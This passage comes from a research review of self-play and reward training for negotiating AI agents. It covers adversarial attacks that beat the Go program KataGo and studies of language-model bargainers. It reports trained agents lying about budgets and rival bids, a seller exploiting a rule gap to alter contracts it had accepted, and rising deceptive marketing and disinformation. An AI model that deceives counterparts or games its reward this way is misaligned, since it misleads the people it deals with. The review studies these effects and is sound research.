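| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
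| Transformer program | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. Training that attacker took 6 percent as much compute as training its victim. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds took 26 percent, and the separately trained attacker took less than 5 percent. A human expert could carry out several of the attacks.

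The defences made attacks harder, especially when the victim searched more. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. But every defended program lost to some new attacker, usually through another version of the ring.

### Why self-play misses these weaknesses

In two-player zero-sum games, self-play is supposed to end at an equilibrium policy, which no opponent can exploit. Such a policy must respond well in every position that any opponent could bring about. Self-play gives the agent practice only in positions that its copies reach, so an opponent that plays absurdly for 200 moves may reach a position where the agent blunders.

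Suppose that copies of an agent playing each other reach a certain kind of position once in a billion games. In 10 million training games, they would reach it an average of 0.01 times, so the network would get practically no correction if it misjudged the position. An attacker that can steer the game there may reach it nearly every time.

The copies also misjudge positions in the same way. If KataGo's network rates a ring of stones as safe, a copy playing the other side is unlikely to try to capture it, so self-play doesn't expose the weakness. Gleave and colleagues describe how self-play can settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change to the policy helps but a very different policy would. Their attackers started from random networks, so their initial play was very different from the victims'.

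The defence experiments give this explanation some support. A little practice from ring positions stopped the original attacker, and changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues name self-play training as a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

Lack of practice can't fully explain these losses, however. The nine-round victim had played many games against ring attacks and still lost to slightly different rings that people find no harder to handle. Its network had failed to generalise from those examples. Wang and colleagues suggest training with populations of agents, or with algorithms designed to approach equilibrium more reliably, though neither Go study tested these remedies.

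Longer self-play can make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive frozen versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per game against an early version and steadily less against later ones. They were small networks trained for only a million steps, so stronger exploiters might have earned more. In a different two-player game, *Reinforcement Learning* found that a policy trained without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all policies from two-player training. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play poker agents do badly when an adversary removes some of their available actions, though an ordinary opponent cannot do this.

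### What an exploiter can do to a bargainer

Bargaining agents trained by self-play should also lack practice against behavior that their copies never show. If an agent's copies never repeat a demand five times, it gets no practice in refusing the fifth time. Sentences also vary more than Go moves, which leaves more room for messages that no copy would send. A person could probably copy a successful trick easily. For example, one trick used on CICERO's imitation model was a single sentence thanking it for a promise that nobody had made.

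An opponent can hurt a negotiation agent by refusing every deal, even if the agent has no flaw to exploit, so a loss in negotiation doesn't mean the same thing as a loss in a zero-sum game. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly for this reason, noting that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative setting such as driving.

In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an attacker rewarded for the victim's losses collected no coins, which reduced every victim's score to zero. The paper's method therefore requires the attacker's policy to be a sensible response to at least one possible partner. With that restriction, one type of attack cut a self-play agent's score from 0.98 to 0.16, while another cut it only to 0.96. In another test, a restricted attacker cut a score from 240 to 4.6. Self-play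 agents can therefore have serious weaknesses outside zero-sum games even when the attacker isn't allowed to sabotage itself.

A simple alternative for attacking a bargaining agent is to reward the attacker for its own points. But such an attacker can also succeed by insisting on a large share. Suppose an agent accepts any offer of at least 3 points out of 10. An exploiter will learn to offer exactly 3 and keep 7. Raising the agent's minimum to 5 protects it from this exploiter, but the agent then gets nothing from a partner who insists on 6, when it could have had 4. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such fundamental conflict between resisting attacks and playing well against ordinary opponents.

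### Tests on negotiation agents

No published study appears to have trained an agent to exploit CICERO, or to exploit a Deal or No Deal agent that learned alongside a copy of itself. Facebook's 2017 experiments came close by using rewards to train agents against a frozen model, but that model had only learned to imitate people. Chawla and colleagues trained an agent against a frozen reward-trained bargainer, but they aimed to build a better negotiator.

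*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) included a similar step in training. Its agents played a version of Deal or No Deal with formal proposals, and each new agent learned a best response to a mixture of earlier ones. With human partners, the best agents achieved about the same combined results as two people trading with each other. This shows they could work with ordinary partners who had not trained to exploit them. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer against a seller instructed to beg, but did not search for the most damaging tactic.

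In the closest direct test, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents against current and earlier versions of themselves, using a learning rule that also took account of the opponent's gains. They then froze an agent and trained a selfish learner against it. They report that the learner moved toward cooperation instead of exploiting the agent. Selfish learners did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model without this training.

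One of their games, Trust-and-Split, has two players exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then submit demands. If the demands add up to more than the pool, each player gets a share proportional to their demand. With 10 coins, a player who asks for 5 against an opponent who asks for 10 gets about 3.3. A player who asks for all 10 gets at least 5, whatever the opponent does. Resisting exploitation is therefore easier here than in Deal or No Deal, where a player who demands everything can end up with nothing.

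## Language models that practise with copies of themselves, 2023 to 2026

A large language model can write fluent English before anyone trains it to bargain, whereas the 2017 agents had to learn it from a few thousand dialogues. Researchers have therefore tried self-play with fewer safeguards, sometimes with no human dialogues and no KL penalty. The effects have depended heavily on how well the model played the game before self-play began.

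### Advice in place of training

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two language models haggle over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game a third model, the critic, read the conversation and gave one player three suggestions. That player kept the transcripts and the advice in its prompt for the next game, while its opponent started afresh. No model's parameters changed, so the player retained what it had learned only while that material stayed in its prompt.

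The opponent was always OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so only GPT-3.5 practised against a copy of itself. One round of advice raised its average selling price from $16.26 to $17.03. Three suggestions picked at random from a list the researchers wrote raised it nearly as much, to $16.83. GPT-3.5 improved much less as a buyer.

Over five rounds, GPT-3.5 got better prices in both roles, but more of its negotiations failed. The average price covers only completed deals, and the balloon had no set cost to the seller, so it's impossible to tell whether the higher price made up for the lost sales. Bergemann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models to imitate synthetic self-play dialogues, before training them against a fixed opponent. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals.

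Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Claude's messages grew longer over the rounds, but they didn't measure the messages' honesty. Their examples suggest that the advice encouraged bluffing. One critic told a Claude seller to mention other interested buyers, although there were none. In its next game the seller claimed that expert artisans had made the balloon by hand and that $15 wouldn't cover its costs. After a critic advised a GPT-4 buyer to act surprised at the price, the buyer said it had seen a similar balloon elsewhere for $14. None of this came from the rules of the game. The critics were probably repeating haggling tips from their training data, in which case the models needed no reward to start bluffing.

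### Ten rounds of Deal or No Deal

Liao and colleagues did change the model's parameters. They took GPT-3.5, gave it the rules of Deal or No Deal but no example dialogues, and had it play against a copy. If a player's items were worth X points to it and the other player's items were worth Y to the other, the player's reward was

R = X + λY.

With λ = 0, each player's reward was only its own points, as in 2017. With λ = 1, it was the two players' combined points, and with λ = −1, it was the player's own points minus the other's.

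In each round of training, the copies played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues that scored above average, trained the model to imitate its own side of them, and repeated the process up to ten times. The loss was

L = − Σ k(D) log p(D),

where p(D) is the probability that the model gives to its own words in dialogue D, and k(D) is 1 for an above-average score and 0 otherwise. A bad dialogue simply drops out, whereas REINFORCE would make its words less probable. A perfect score also counts no more than one just above the average.

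The untrained model was so bad at the game that this filter first taught it to finish games. With λ = 0, it reached a deal with its copy in 6.8 percent of games and averaged 0.4 points, so a dialogue needed only one point to pass. At most 68 of the first 1,000 dialogues could have passed.

Sixty crowdworkers then played against the models. The table shows results before and after training.

| Reward | Partner | Average reward | Deals reached |
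|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Copy | 0.4 to 5.8 | 6.8% to 96.4% |
| Own points | People | 0.8 to 4.9 | 13.3% to 76.5% |
| Both players' points | Copy | 0.7 to 12.1 | 6.8% to 91.0% |
| Both players' points | People | 4.6 to 11.6 | 32.7% to 64.0% |

The deal rates come from the tenth round, but some of the scores are from earlier rounds because the cooperative model's results with people peaked before the end.

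### Why the gains carried over to people

The imitation model of 2017 had scored 4.7 points with people and reached a deal 76.5 percent of the time, and reward training had reduced both figures. Ten rounds of self-play therefore brought GPT-3.5 roughly to the level a far smaller network had reached by imitating thousands of human dialogues. The comparison is loose because the crowdworkers were paid differently. The 2017 workers got a bonus only for a perfect score, while Liao and colleagues paid 20 cents per point in this version of the game, which gave people more reason to accept a modest deal.

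Almost all of the improvement came from completing more games. In games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds of training (correlation −0.04). GPT-3.5 at first invented items and submitted proposals that contradicted the conversation, and correcting those faults helps with any partner. The 2017 agents could already close deals, so training them for reward led them to make demands that people refused.

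GPT-3.5 did better when it first learned from 300 of the human games. It then scored 4.8 with people. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, more than any of the 2017 agents scored. When it first learned from games played by GPT-4 instead, two rounds of self-play raised its score with people from 4.2 to 5.8, but a third lowered it to 3.6. In that third round, its score against its copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so the self-play scores barely reflected the decline with people. This was a single run, and some of the drop may be due to chance.

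Dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words when each player was rewarded for its own points. They became much longer when the players shared a reward, and some people did not read the long messages properly. GPT-4 checked the messages between copies for false statements about an item's value, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted an agreement. The share with at least one of these faults fell from 27 to 6 percent in the selfish game and from 24 to 4 percent in the cooperative one.

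Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception reported in 2017. But their measure combines lies with mistakes, and the untrained model made a great many mistakes, so the measure doesn't show whether the trained model misled its partner less often. It would also miss feigned interest, which requires no false statement.

### Proposals written backwards

After the discussion, each player is supposed to submit the items it will take. When trained with λ = −1, the model instead learned to submit the items its opponent should take, a convention that people did not share.

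Suppose the pool is three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the first will take two books and both hats. The first player should enter two books and two hats, and the second should enter one book and the ball. If each enters the other's share, the entries still add up to the pool, so the game accepts the deal and each player receives the items meant for the other. If only the first player does this, both enter one book and the ball, and the deal fails because the entries don't add up to the pool.

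Agreement between copies rose during training, but about 95 percent of preliminary games with people failed. The model also did not improve against GPT-4. People had other reasons to refuse, since in this version a player who is about to come out behind does better with no deal. Still, the backward proposals would have spoiled even a deal that both sides wanted.

Liao and colleagues blame the shortage of successful games. So few dialogues earned a positive score that they also kept those that scored zero but ended in a valid deal. With so few examples, some accidental successes could teach the model a bad habit. Checking the wording would not have revealed the problem, because every sentence in the dialogue could be ordinary English.

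### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play mainly to improve models' reasoning in mathematics and science. Their models played noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. The winner of each game scored 1, the loser scored −1, and a draw scored 0. Under this rule, a trade that benefits both players can't raise both scores, which removes the usual reason to negotiate.

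One set of parameters plays both seats, and the prompt tells the model which seat it has. This makes the training signal noisy, because one seat may be easier to win from. The researchers therefore keep a separate running average, b, for each role in each game and subtract it from the result, R:

b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R, and A = R − b.

The advantage, A, sets how strongly the update reinforces the player's words. It is the player's result, 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, minus the average result for that player's role. Suppose the first player wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest, for an average of 0.4. Its wins count as 0.6 and its losses as −1.4, while the second player's wins count as 1.4 and its losses as −0.6. A single average for both roles would be zero, because the two results of each game cancel, so subtracting it would change nothing.

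Without this correction, the reasoning that the models wrote out before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within roughly 200 training steps, and their accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 12 percent. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to the noisy updates. With the correction, the reasoning settled at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and accuracy rose.

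Self-play training on Simple Negotiation alone raised a small Qwen model's negotiation win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 15.6 to 39.1 percent. Training on noughts and crosses alone raised it to 30.5 percent, so much of the improvement was probably a general ability to follow the rules of a game. An instruction-tuned model without the self-play training won 46.2 percent, more than either.

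The researchers used no KL penalty. They tracked the length and type of the model's private reasoning, but reported no measure of whether its messages to the other player were honest or stayed close to human usage. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares a newer training method with SPIRAL on a similar game, where players with private values trade five kinds of resources.

### Reaching agreement with a frozen copy

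Some of this work aims at agreement rather than winning. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model and a copy of itself discussed moral dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. Each copy argued from a different position, for example cutting costs or protecting quality. They had up to seven turns to agree on a plan, which the copy being trained then wrote up.

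GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two copies had agreed and scored their plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a broad ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failure to agree scored 0. Neither copy had a private payoff, so neither could gain a larger share by lying.

The researchers froze the second copy but replaced it with the current model at each training iteration. The setup is therefore closer to two agents learning together than to the 2017 experiment, where the partner never changed. This training didn't use a KL penalty either.

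The reward for the plan trained the words of the discussion that led to it. For each dilemma the copies held eight discussions, and each one's advantage was

A = (r − mean of the eight scores) / their standard deviation.

If seven discussions score 4 and one fails with a score of 0, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. Each success gets an advantage of about 0.4, and the failure gets −2.6. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to avoid deadlock, even when disagreement is justified.

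The agreement rate rose from about 91 to 97 percent during training, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 rated the trained model's handling of the conflict above the original model's in 63 percent of the comparisons where it gave a consistent answer. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They report no negotiations with people, so the gains may partly come from the copies learning to agree with each other.

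General tests showed little damage to the model's abilities. Its score for following instructions, for example, rose from 85.5 to 85.9 percent. The researchers did not measure honesty, though one of their examples suggests that they should have. In it, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommends persuading the client to come forward and claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", although the client could refuse. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for making the same kind of promise.

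### Copies that bargain for their own gain

When each copy has its own payoff, ordinary reinforcement learning can make both copies greedy. Piche and colleagues found this with several open language models in three games, even though the models initially tended to cooperate. One of the games, like Trust-and-Split, divides items in proportion to the players' demands, but its players don't exchange messages.

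Suppose ten hats are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If both demand all ten, they get five each, worth 50 and 5 points. The first player would get 100 points by taking all ten, and over many rounds the players could take turns. But in any single round, each player still gains by asking for more. In Trust-and-Split, copies that always demand everything get the same division whether or not their messages are true.

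The researchers' remedy was to change the weight that training puts on each action. Let Aₜ be the agent's own advantage from its action in round t, and Bₜ the opponent's. Ordinary training uses Aₜ alone. Their rule uses

Aₜ + c Bₜ Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ,

where the sum runs over earlier rounds, γ gives recent rounds more weight and c is a constant. If the agent has been doing well, the second term reinforces actions that help the opponent. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and gives the opponent 4. When c times the sum is 0.5, the total is 1 and training encourages the action. At −0.5 the total is −3 and training discourages it. The trained agents cooperated with willing partners and punished greedy ones.

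Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured honesty directly in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where a buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, haggle over groceries. GPT-5.2, which is given both limits, rates honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. The five models tested had no bargaining training and played against copies of themselves. Even so, when only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, roughly "misleading but technically true".

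Training on profit made the agents better at getting good prices but less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the buyer and the seller together, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split, and total gains fell. Every completed deal in this game yields the full gain from trade whatever the price, so more negotiations must have failed.

Training had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, making its false statements rarer, probably because they were largely confusions that ruined deals. The 2026 models already reached a deal at least 97.5 percent of the time before training, so they could improve mainly on price, and misleading the other side about one's limit is a plausible way to get a better one.

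## Language models rewarded for bargaining with other partners, 2025 and 2026

Some language models became greedier or less honest after practising with copies of themselves, but the cause may have been the reward researchers gave them for getting good terms. That reward could have the same effect with any partner. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are a useful comparison because they used similar rewards with other partners.

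In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer learned to haggle with a seller that never changed, though both started as the same Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Facebook's 2017 agents had also trained against a frozen copy of themselves. Two other studies used frozen partners unrelated to the learner. Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller Qwen models against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Google's Gemma 4 models against two later OpenAI models. Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent partly because agents that learn together can adapt to each other and settle into degenerate habits.

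### A buyer that learned to open low

The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has a private budget B, and the seller has a private cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

In one of the paper's examples, a bottle of cologne is listed at $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. Buying at $30 gives the buyer a reward of 26/32.76, or about 0.79, while buying at $56 or failing to agree gives 0. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, every possible deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does best to walk away. A bid above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The researchers used no human dialogues or KL penalty.

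The buyer's behaviour went through four phases over 60 rounds of training, with 512 negotiations in each round. The untrained model opened close to its budget, and in the first 12 rounds it learned to open much lower. By about round 20 its offers were so low that the seller kept refusing, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the share of deals recovered. From round 30 its opening offers fell again, but it still reached deals in about 90 percent of negotiations.

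The deadlock in the second phase resembles the stubborn bargaining that He and colleagues produced in 2018. But the Qwen seller was harder to push into concessions than their frozen partner, partly because a program blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost. The buyer therefore had to find a price the seller would accept.

The paper attributes the last phase to better persuasion. However, the buyer had about 15,000 more negotiations with the same frozen seller during that phase and may simply have learned how low this seller would go. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have kept the buyer's offers and replaced its messages with neutral ones. The cologne example is weak evidence of persuasion. The trained buyer opened at $10, the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, and after more haggling they agreed on $30.

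On products not used in training, the buyer's average reward was 0.766, compared with 0.402 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the other models tested. The researchers ran these comparisons themselves, and the test favoured their buyer because it had practised with the same seller, while the other models received only written instructions.

### Holding out or closing the deal

Bergemann and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first imitated dialogues in which another language model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with a copy of itself. They then negotiated with GPT-4.1 for a reward:

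R = 0.5 × valid commands + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistent offers + share of the gain.

The gain is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the share of the gain is 0 if there is no deal. A KL penalty kept the models close to the versions trained by imitation.

The table shows results against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which the learners had not bargained with in training. The shares of the gain include only completed deals. The last two rows come from negotiations in which no price could satisfy both sides.

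| Measure | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the gain | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share of the gain | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deals reached | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deals reached | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's deals below its own limit | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
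| 8B seller's deals below its own limit | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, but reward training made them close deals again. Bergemann and colleagues call this a deal-closing bias. They trace it to the reward, which gives 0 for the share of the gain whether a model walks away or agrees to a loss. A seller that can't make a profitable deal therefore has little incentive to refuse a losing one.

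Closing more deals sometimes improved the seller's overall result. After imitation training, the 14B seller took at most about 68 percent of the gain in its deals with GPT-4.1, but it reached a deal less than half the time. With failures counted as 0, it averaged at most 34 percent, compared with 38 percent for the untrained model and 40 percent for the reward-trained model.

Reward training made the 8B buyer worse at bargaining. After imitation, it reached a deal in 69.8 percent of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and averaged about 28 percent of the gain. After reward training, it could not have averaged more than 20.4 percent, even if it had closed every deal. Its score therefore fell on the one part of the reward that measures good bargaining. The equal treatment of refusals and bad deals doesn't explain this fall. The reward for consistent offers may have contributed, because it penalised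 the model for proposing worse terms than the opponent had already rejected, which discourages a negotiator from holding out.

The 8B seller made deals at a loss with o3-mini in 1 of 400 negotiations after imitation training and in 26 of 400 after reward training. The untrained model made 16, so the increase from that starting point could be chance. A direct penalty for breaking the price limit seems to prevent this fault. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used a penalty of −1, and the share of negotiations in which the buyer bid above its budget fell from 10.35 to 0.10 percent.

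### What sellers of different sizes gained

Tabacof and Joglekar trained language models of four sizes as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The two sides always disagree about some terms, such as the price, but on others they may care about different things, so a trade can help both. A seller's score runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and a failed negotiation scores −0.3.

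The researchers tested the sellers against two buyers that the sellers hadn't trained with, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. Each seller took part in the same 1,152 negotiations. The researchers also varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters.

| Seller's size | Untrained score | Gain at the standard rate | Gain at three times the rate |
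|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

The smallest model seemed unable to learn at the standard rate. At the higher rate, it improved with about half as many training steps, and the 4.5B model gained the most. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different design from the larger ones, so the results don't establish a general rule about size.

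These results do count against treating training as a substitute for size. At three times the standard rate, the 2.3B seller reached 0.460, well below the untrained 12B seller. The April paper on the Qwen buyer had concluded that training mattered far more than parameter count, but it compared one trained model with larger untrained ones and didn't train models of several sizes.

Most of the two larger sellers' gains at the standard rate came from the buyers. In negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training, the 12B seller's score rose by 0.065 and the buyers' fell by 0.057. The 31B seller's score rose by 0.078 and the buyers' fell by 0.072. At the higher rate, the buyers' losses were about half the sellers' gains, so these sellers also found contracts with a larger combined value. The reward counted only the seller's side in both cases.

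The larger sellers also learned to start with demands. The 31B seller named at least one term in its first message in 26.0 percent of negotiations before training and 99.7 percent after training at the higher rate. Its opening terms would have scored 0.757 on average if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and the final deals scored 0.135 less. The Qwen buyer that offered $10 for cologne also opened with an extreme offer and then made some concessions. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test whether the openings caused the gains, and the 4.5B seller improved the most even though it opened with terms only about a fifth of the time.

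### Partners they had not met

The trained Qwen buyer's average reward fell from 0.766 with the seller it had trained against to 0.408 when GPT-5.4 played the seller. GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer also fell by about half, from 0.402 to 0.182, so a tougher seller explains much of the drop. But the Qwen buyer also made fewer deals, reaching agreement in 92 percent of negotiations with its training partner and 75 percent with GPT-5.4, whereas GPT-5.4 as a buyer stayed above 91 percent with both. The Qwen buyer still had the highest reward of the models tested, but its tactics worked better with its training partner than with an unfamiliar seller.

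The same paper reports tests against three hostile sellers. The buyer's average reward was 0.695 against a seller that begged, 0.499 against one that insulted the buyer and 0.117 against one that refused to budge. All three sellers were the training partner with an extra paragraph in its instructions, so these tests changed the partner's manner more than the partner itself. The size of the buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 is uncertain in two cases because the paper gives conflicting rewards for GPT-5.4. Its reward is given as both 0.126 and 0.227 against the insulting seller, and as both −0.001 and 0.026 against the seller that refused to budge.

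Tabacof and Joglekar found a clearer failure when they trained another 2.3B seller at ten times the standard learning rate. Its overall score rose by 0.050, but it gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and nothing measurable against Claude Sonnet 5. Both of its training partners had been OpenAI models, so it had probably learned to exploit a weakness they shared with Terra. Because the researchers tested it against only one buyer from each company, they couldn't tell whether the whole OpenAI family had that weakness.

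In negotiations that failed, this seller typically repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. Agents in 2017 and 2018 had learned similar habits from frozen models that imitated people. This seller's partner was neither a copy of the seller nor an imitation of people, which suggests that an agent can learn to be stubborn from any fixed partner with a weakness.

The gains were also smaller on a type of sale the sellers had not trained on. Tabacof and Joglekar left used-car sales out of the training and tested each seller on 128 of them. Only two of the eight trained sellers did clearly better than their untrained versions, but the test was small and could have missed real gains.

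None of these studies trained an opponent to beat the finished agent, so they don't show how much a determined exploiter could take from it.

### Stock phrases and altered acceptances

The 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate also wrote badly. It began 53.4 percent of its turns with "I appreciate", up from 16.1 percent before training. A stray fragment of the code it used to submit its offer appeared in 91.6 percent of its messages. Some messages included unfilled blanks, such as a place for the seller to mention its specialty.

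Training used a KL penalty throughout. When the researchers tested this seller after 56 training steps, its measured divergence from its original model was 0.313. The 31B seller trained at three times the standard rate had diverged more, at 0.437, but leaked no code and left no blanks. It did repeat itself, starting 30.3 percent of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4 percent for the version trained at the standard rate. Divergence from the original model was therefore a poor predictor of bad writing.

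Repetitive language can therefore develop even when only one model is learning, as long as its frozen partner keeps bargaining despite the repetition. The two still can't develop a private code together, because the frozen partner doesn't learn.

A gap in the training rules let a seller attach terms when it accepted an offer, and the program applied those terms before closing the deal. The seller could therefore accept one contract and receive another. Some of Facebook's earlier agents had similarly appeared to accept an offer while changing it.

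In the tests, the program ignored the added terms. Acceptances with added terms made up at most 5 percent of those that closed a deal for the untrained sellers and the sellers trained at the standard rate, and 56 percent for the seller trained at ten times that rate. Some may have been careless formatting, since this seller's output was generally poor. But training rewarded the habit whenever the altered terms were better for the seller, and the buyer had no chance to object.

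### False claims about budgets and products

In the cologne dialogue, the trained buyer also falsely told the seller, "I can go no higher," after offering $30. It had $26 of its budget left and had just noted in its private reasoning that it could afford $35. The untrained buyer had truthfully named $56 as its maximum and then paid it.

One example can't show how often training had this effect, and neither model needed to learn much to bluff. The frozen seller also bluffed, claiming it couldn't go below $30 for an item that cost it $23.24. The trained buyer's opening plea that it was "really tight on budget" closely follows a sample message in its instructions. The researchers counted bids above the budget but not false statements. Bergemann and colleagues, and Tabacof and Joglekar, also measured deals and payoffs but not whether the messages were true.

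Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that talks to several buyers separately and has too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Untrained models tended to settle on the highest bidder so far, even if another buyer had a larger budget. The researchers report that their seller learned to probe for the richer buyers and made much larger profits than leading general models. No buyer can see the other conversations, so none could check a claim about a rival's bid, and a reward based on profit doesn't discourage the seller from inventing a bid.

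El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured deception before and after competitive training, though with sales pitches instead of negotiations. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote pairs of pitches for real products. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the two pitches. Each model then learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch misrepresented the product.

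| Model and training | Change in win rate over the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | +0.08 points | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | +0.52 points | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | +6.26 points | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | +5.93 points | 2.60% |

The win rates compare each trained model with its untrained version, so 50 percent would be a tie. Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but from a very low level. Assuming one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's largest increase was from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15, which could be due to chance.

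The increases in misrepresentation also don't correspond to the gains in sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most with the training that barely improved its win rate. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained on winning pitches and the deception figure from Llama trained on pitches and comments.

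El and Zou found larger changes in other kinds of writing. In social media posts about news stories, the same two kinds of training raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66 percent to 3.97 or 4.79 percent and lowered Llama's from 7.78 percent to 6.64 or 5.53 percent. In election messages, both kinds of training raised disinformation in both models, by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

This experiment still made some use of copies, since both pitches in each training pair came from the same model. But a different model played the customers who chose between them. If the customers preferred a false claim, training reinforced it, even though the customer model did not learn alongside the model being trained.
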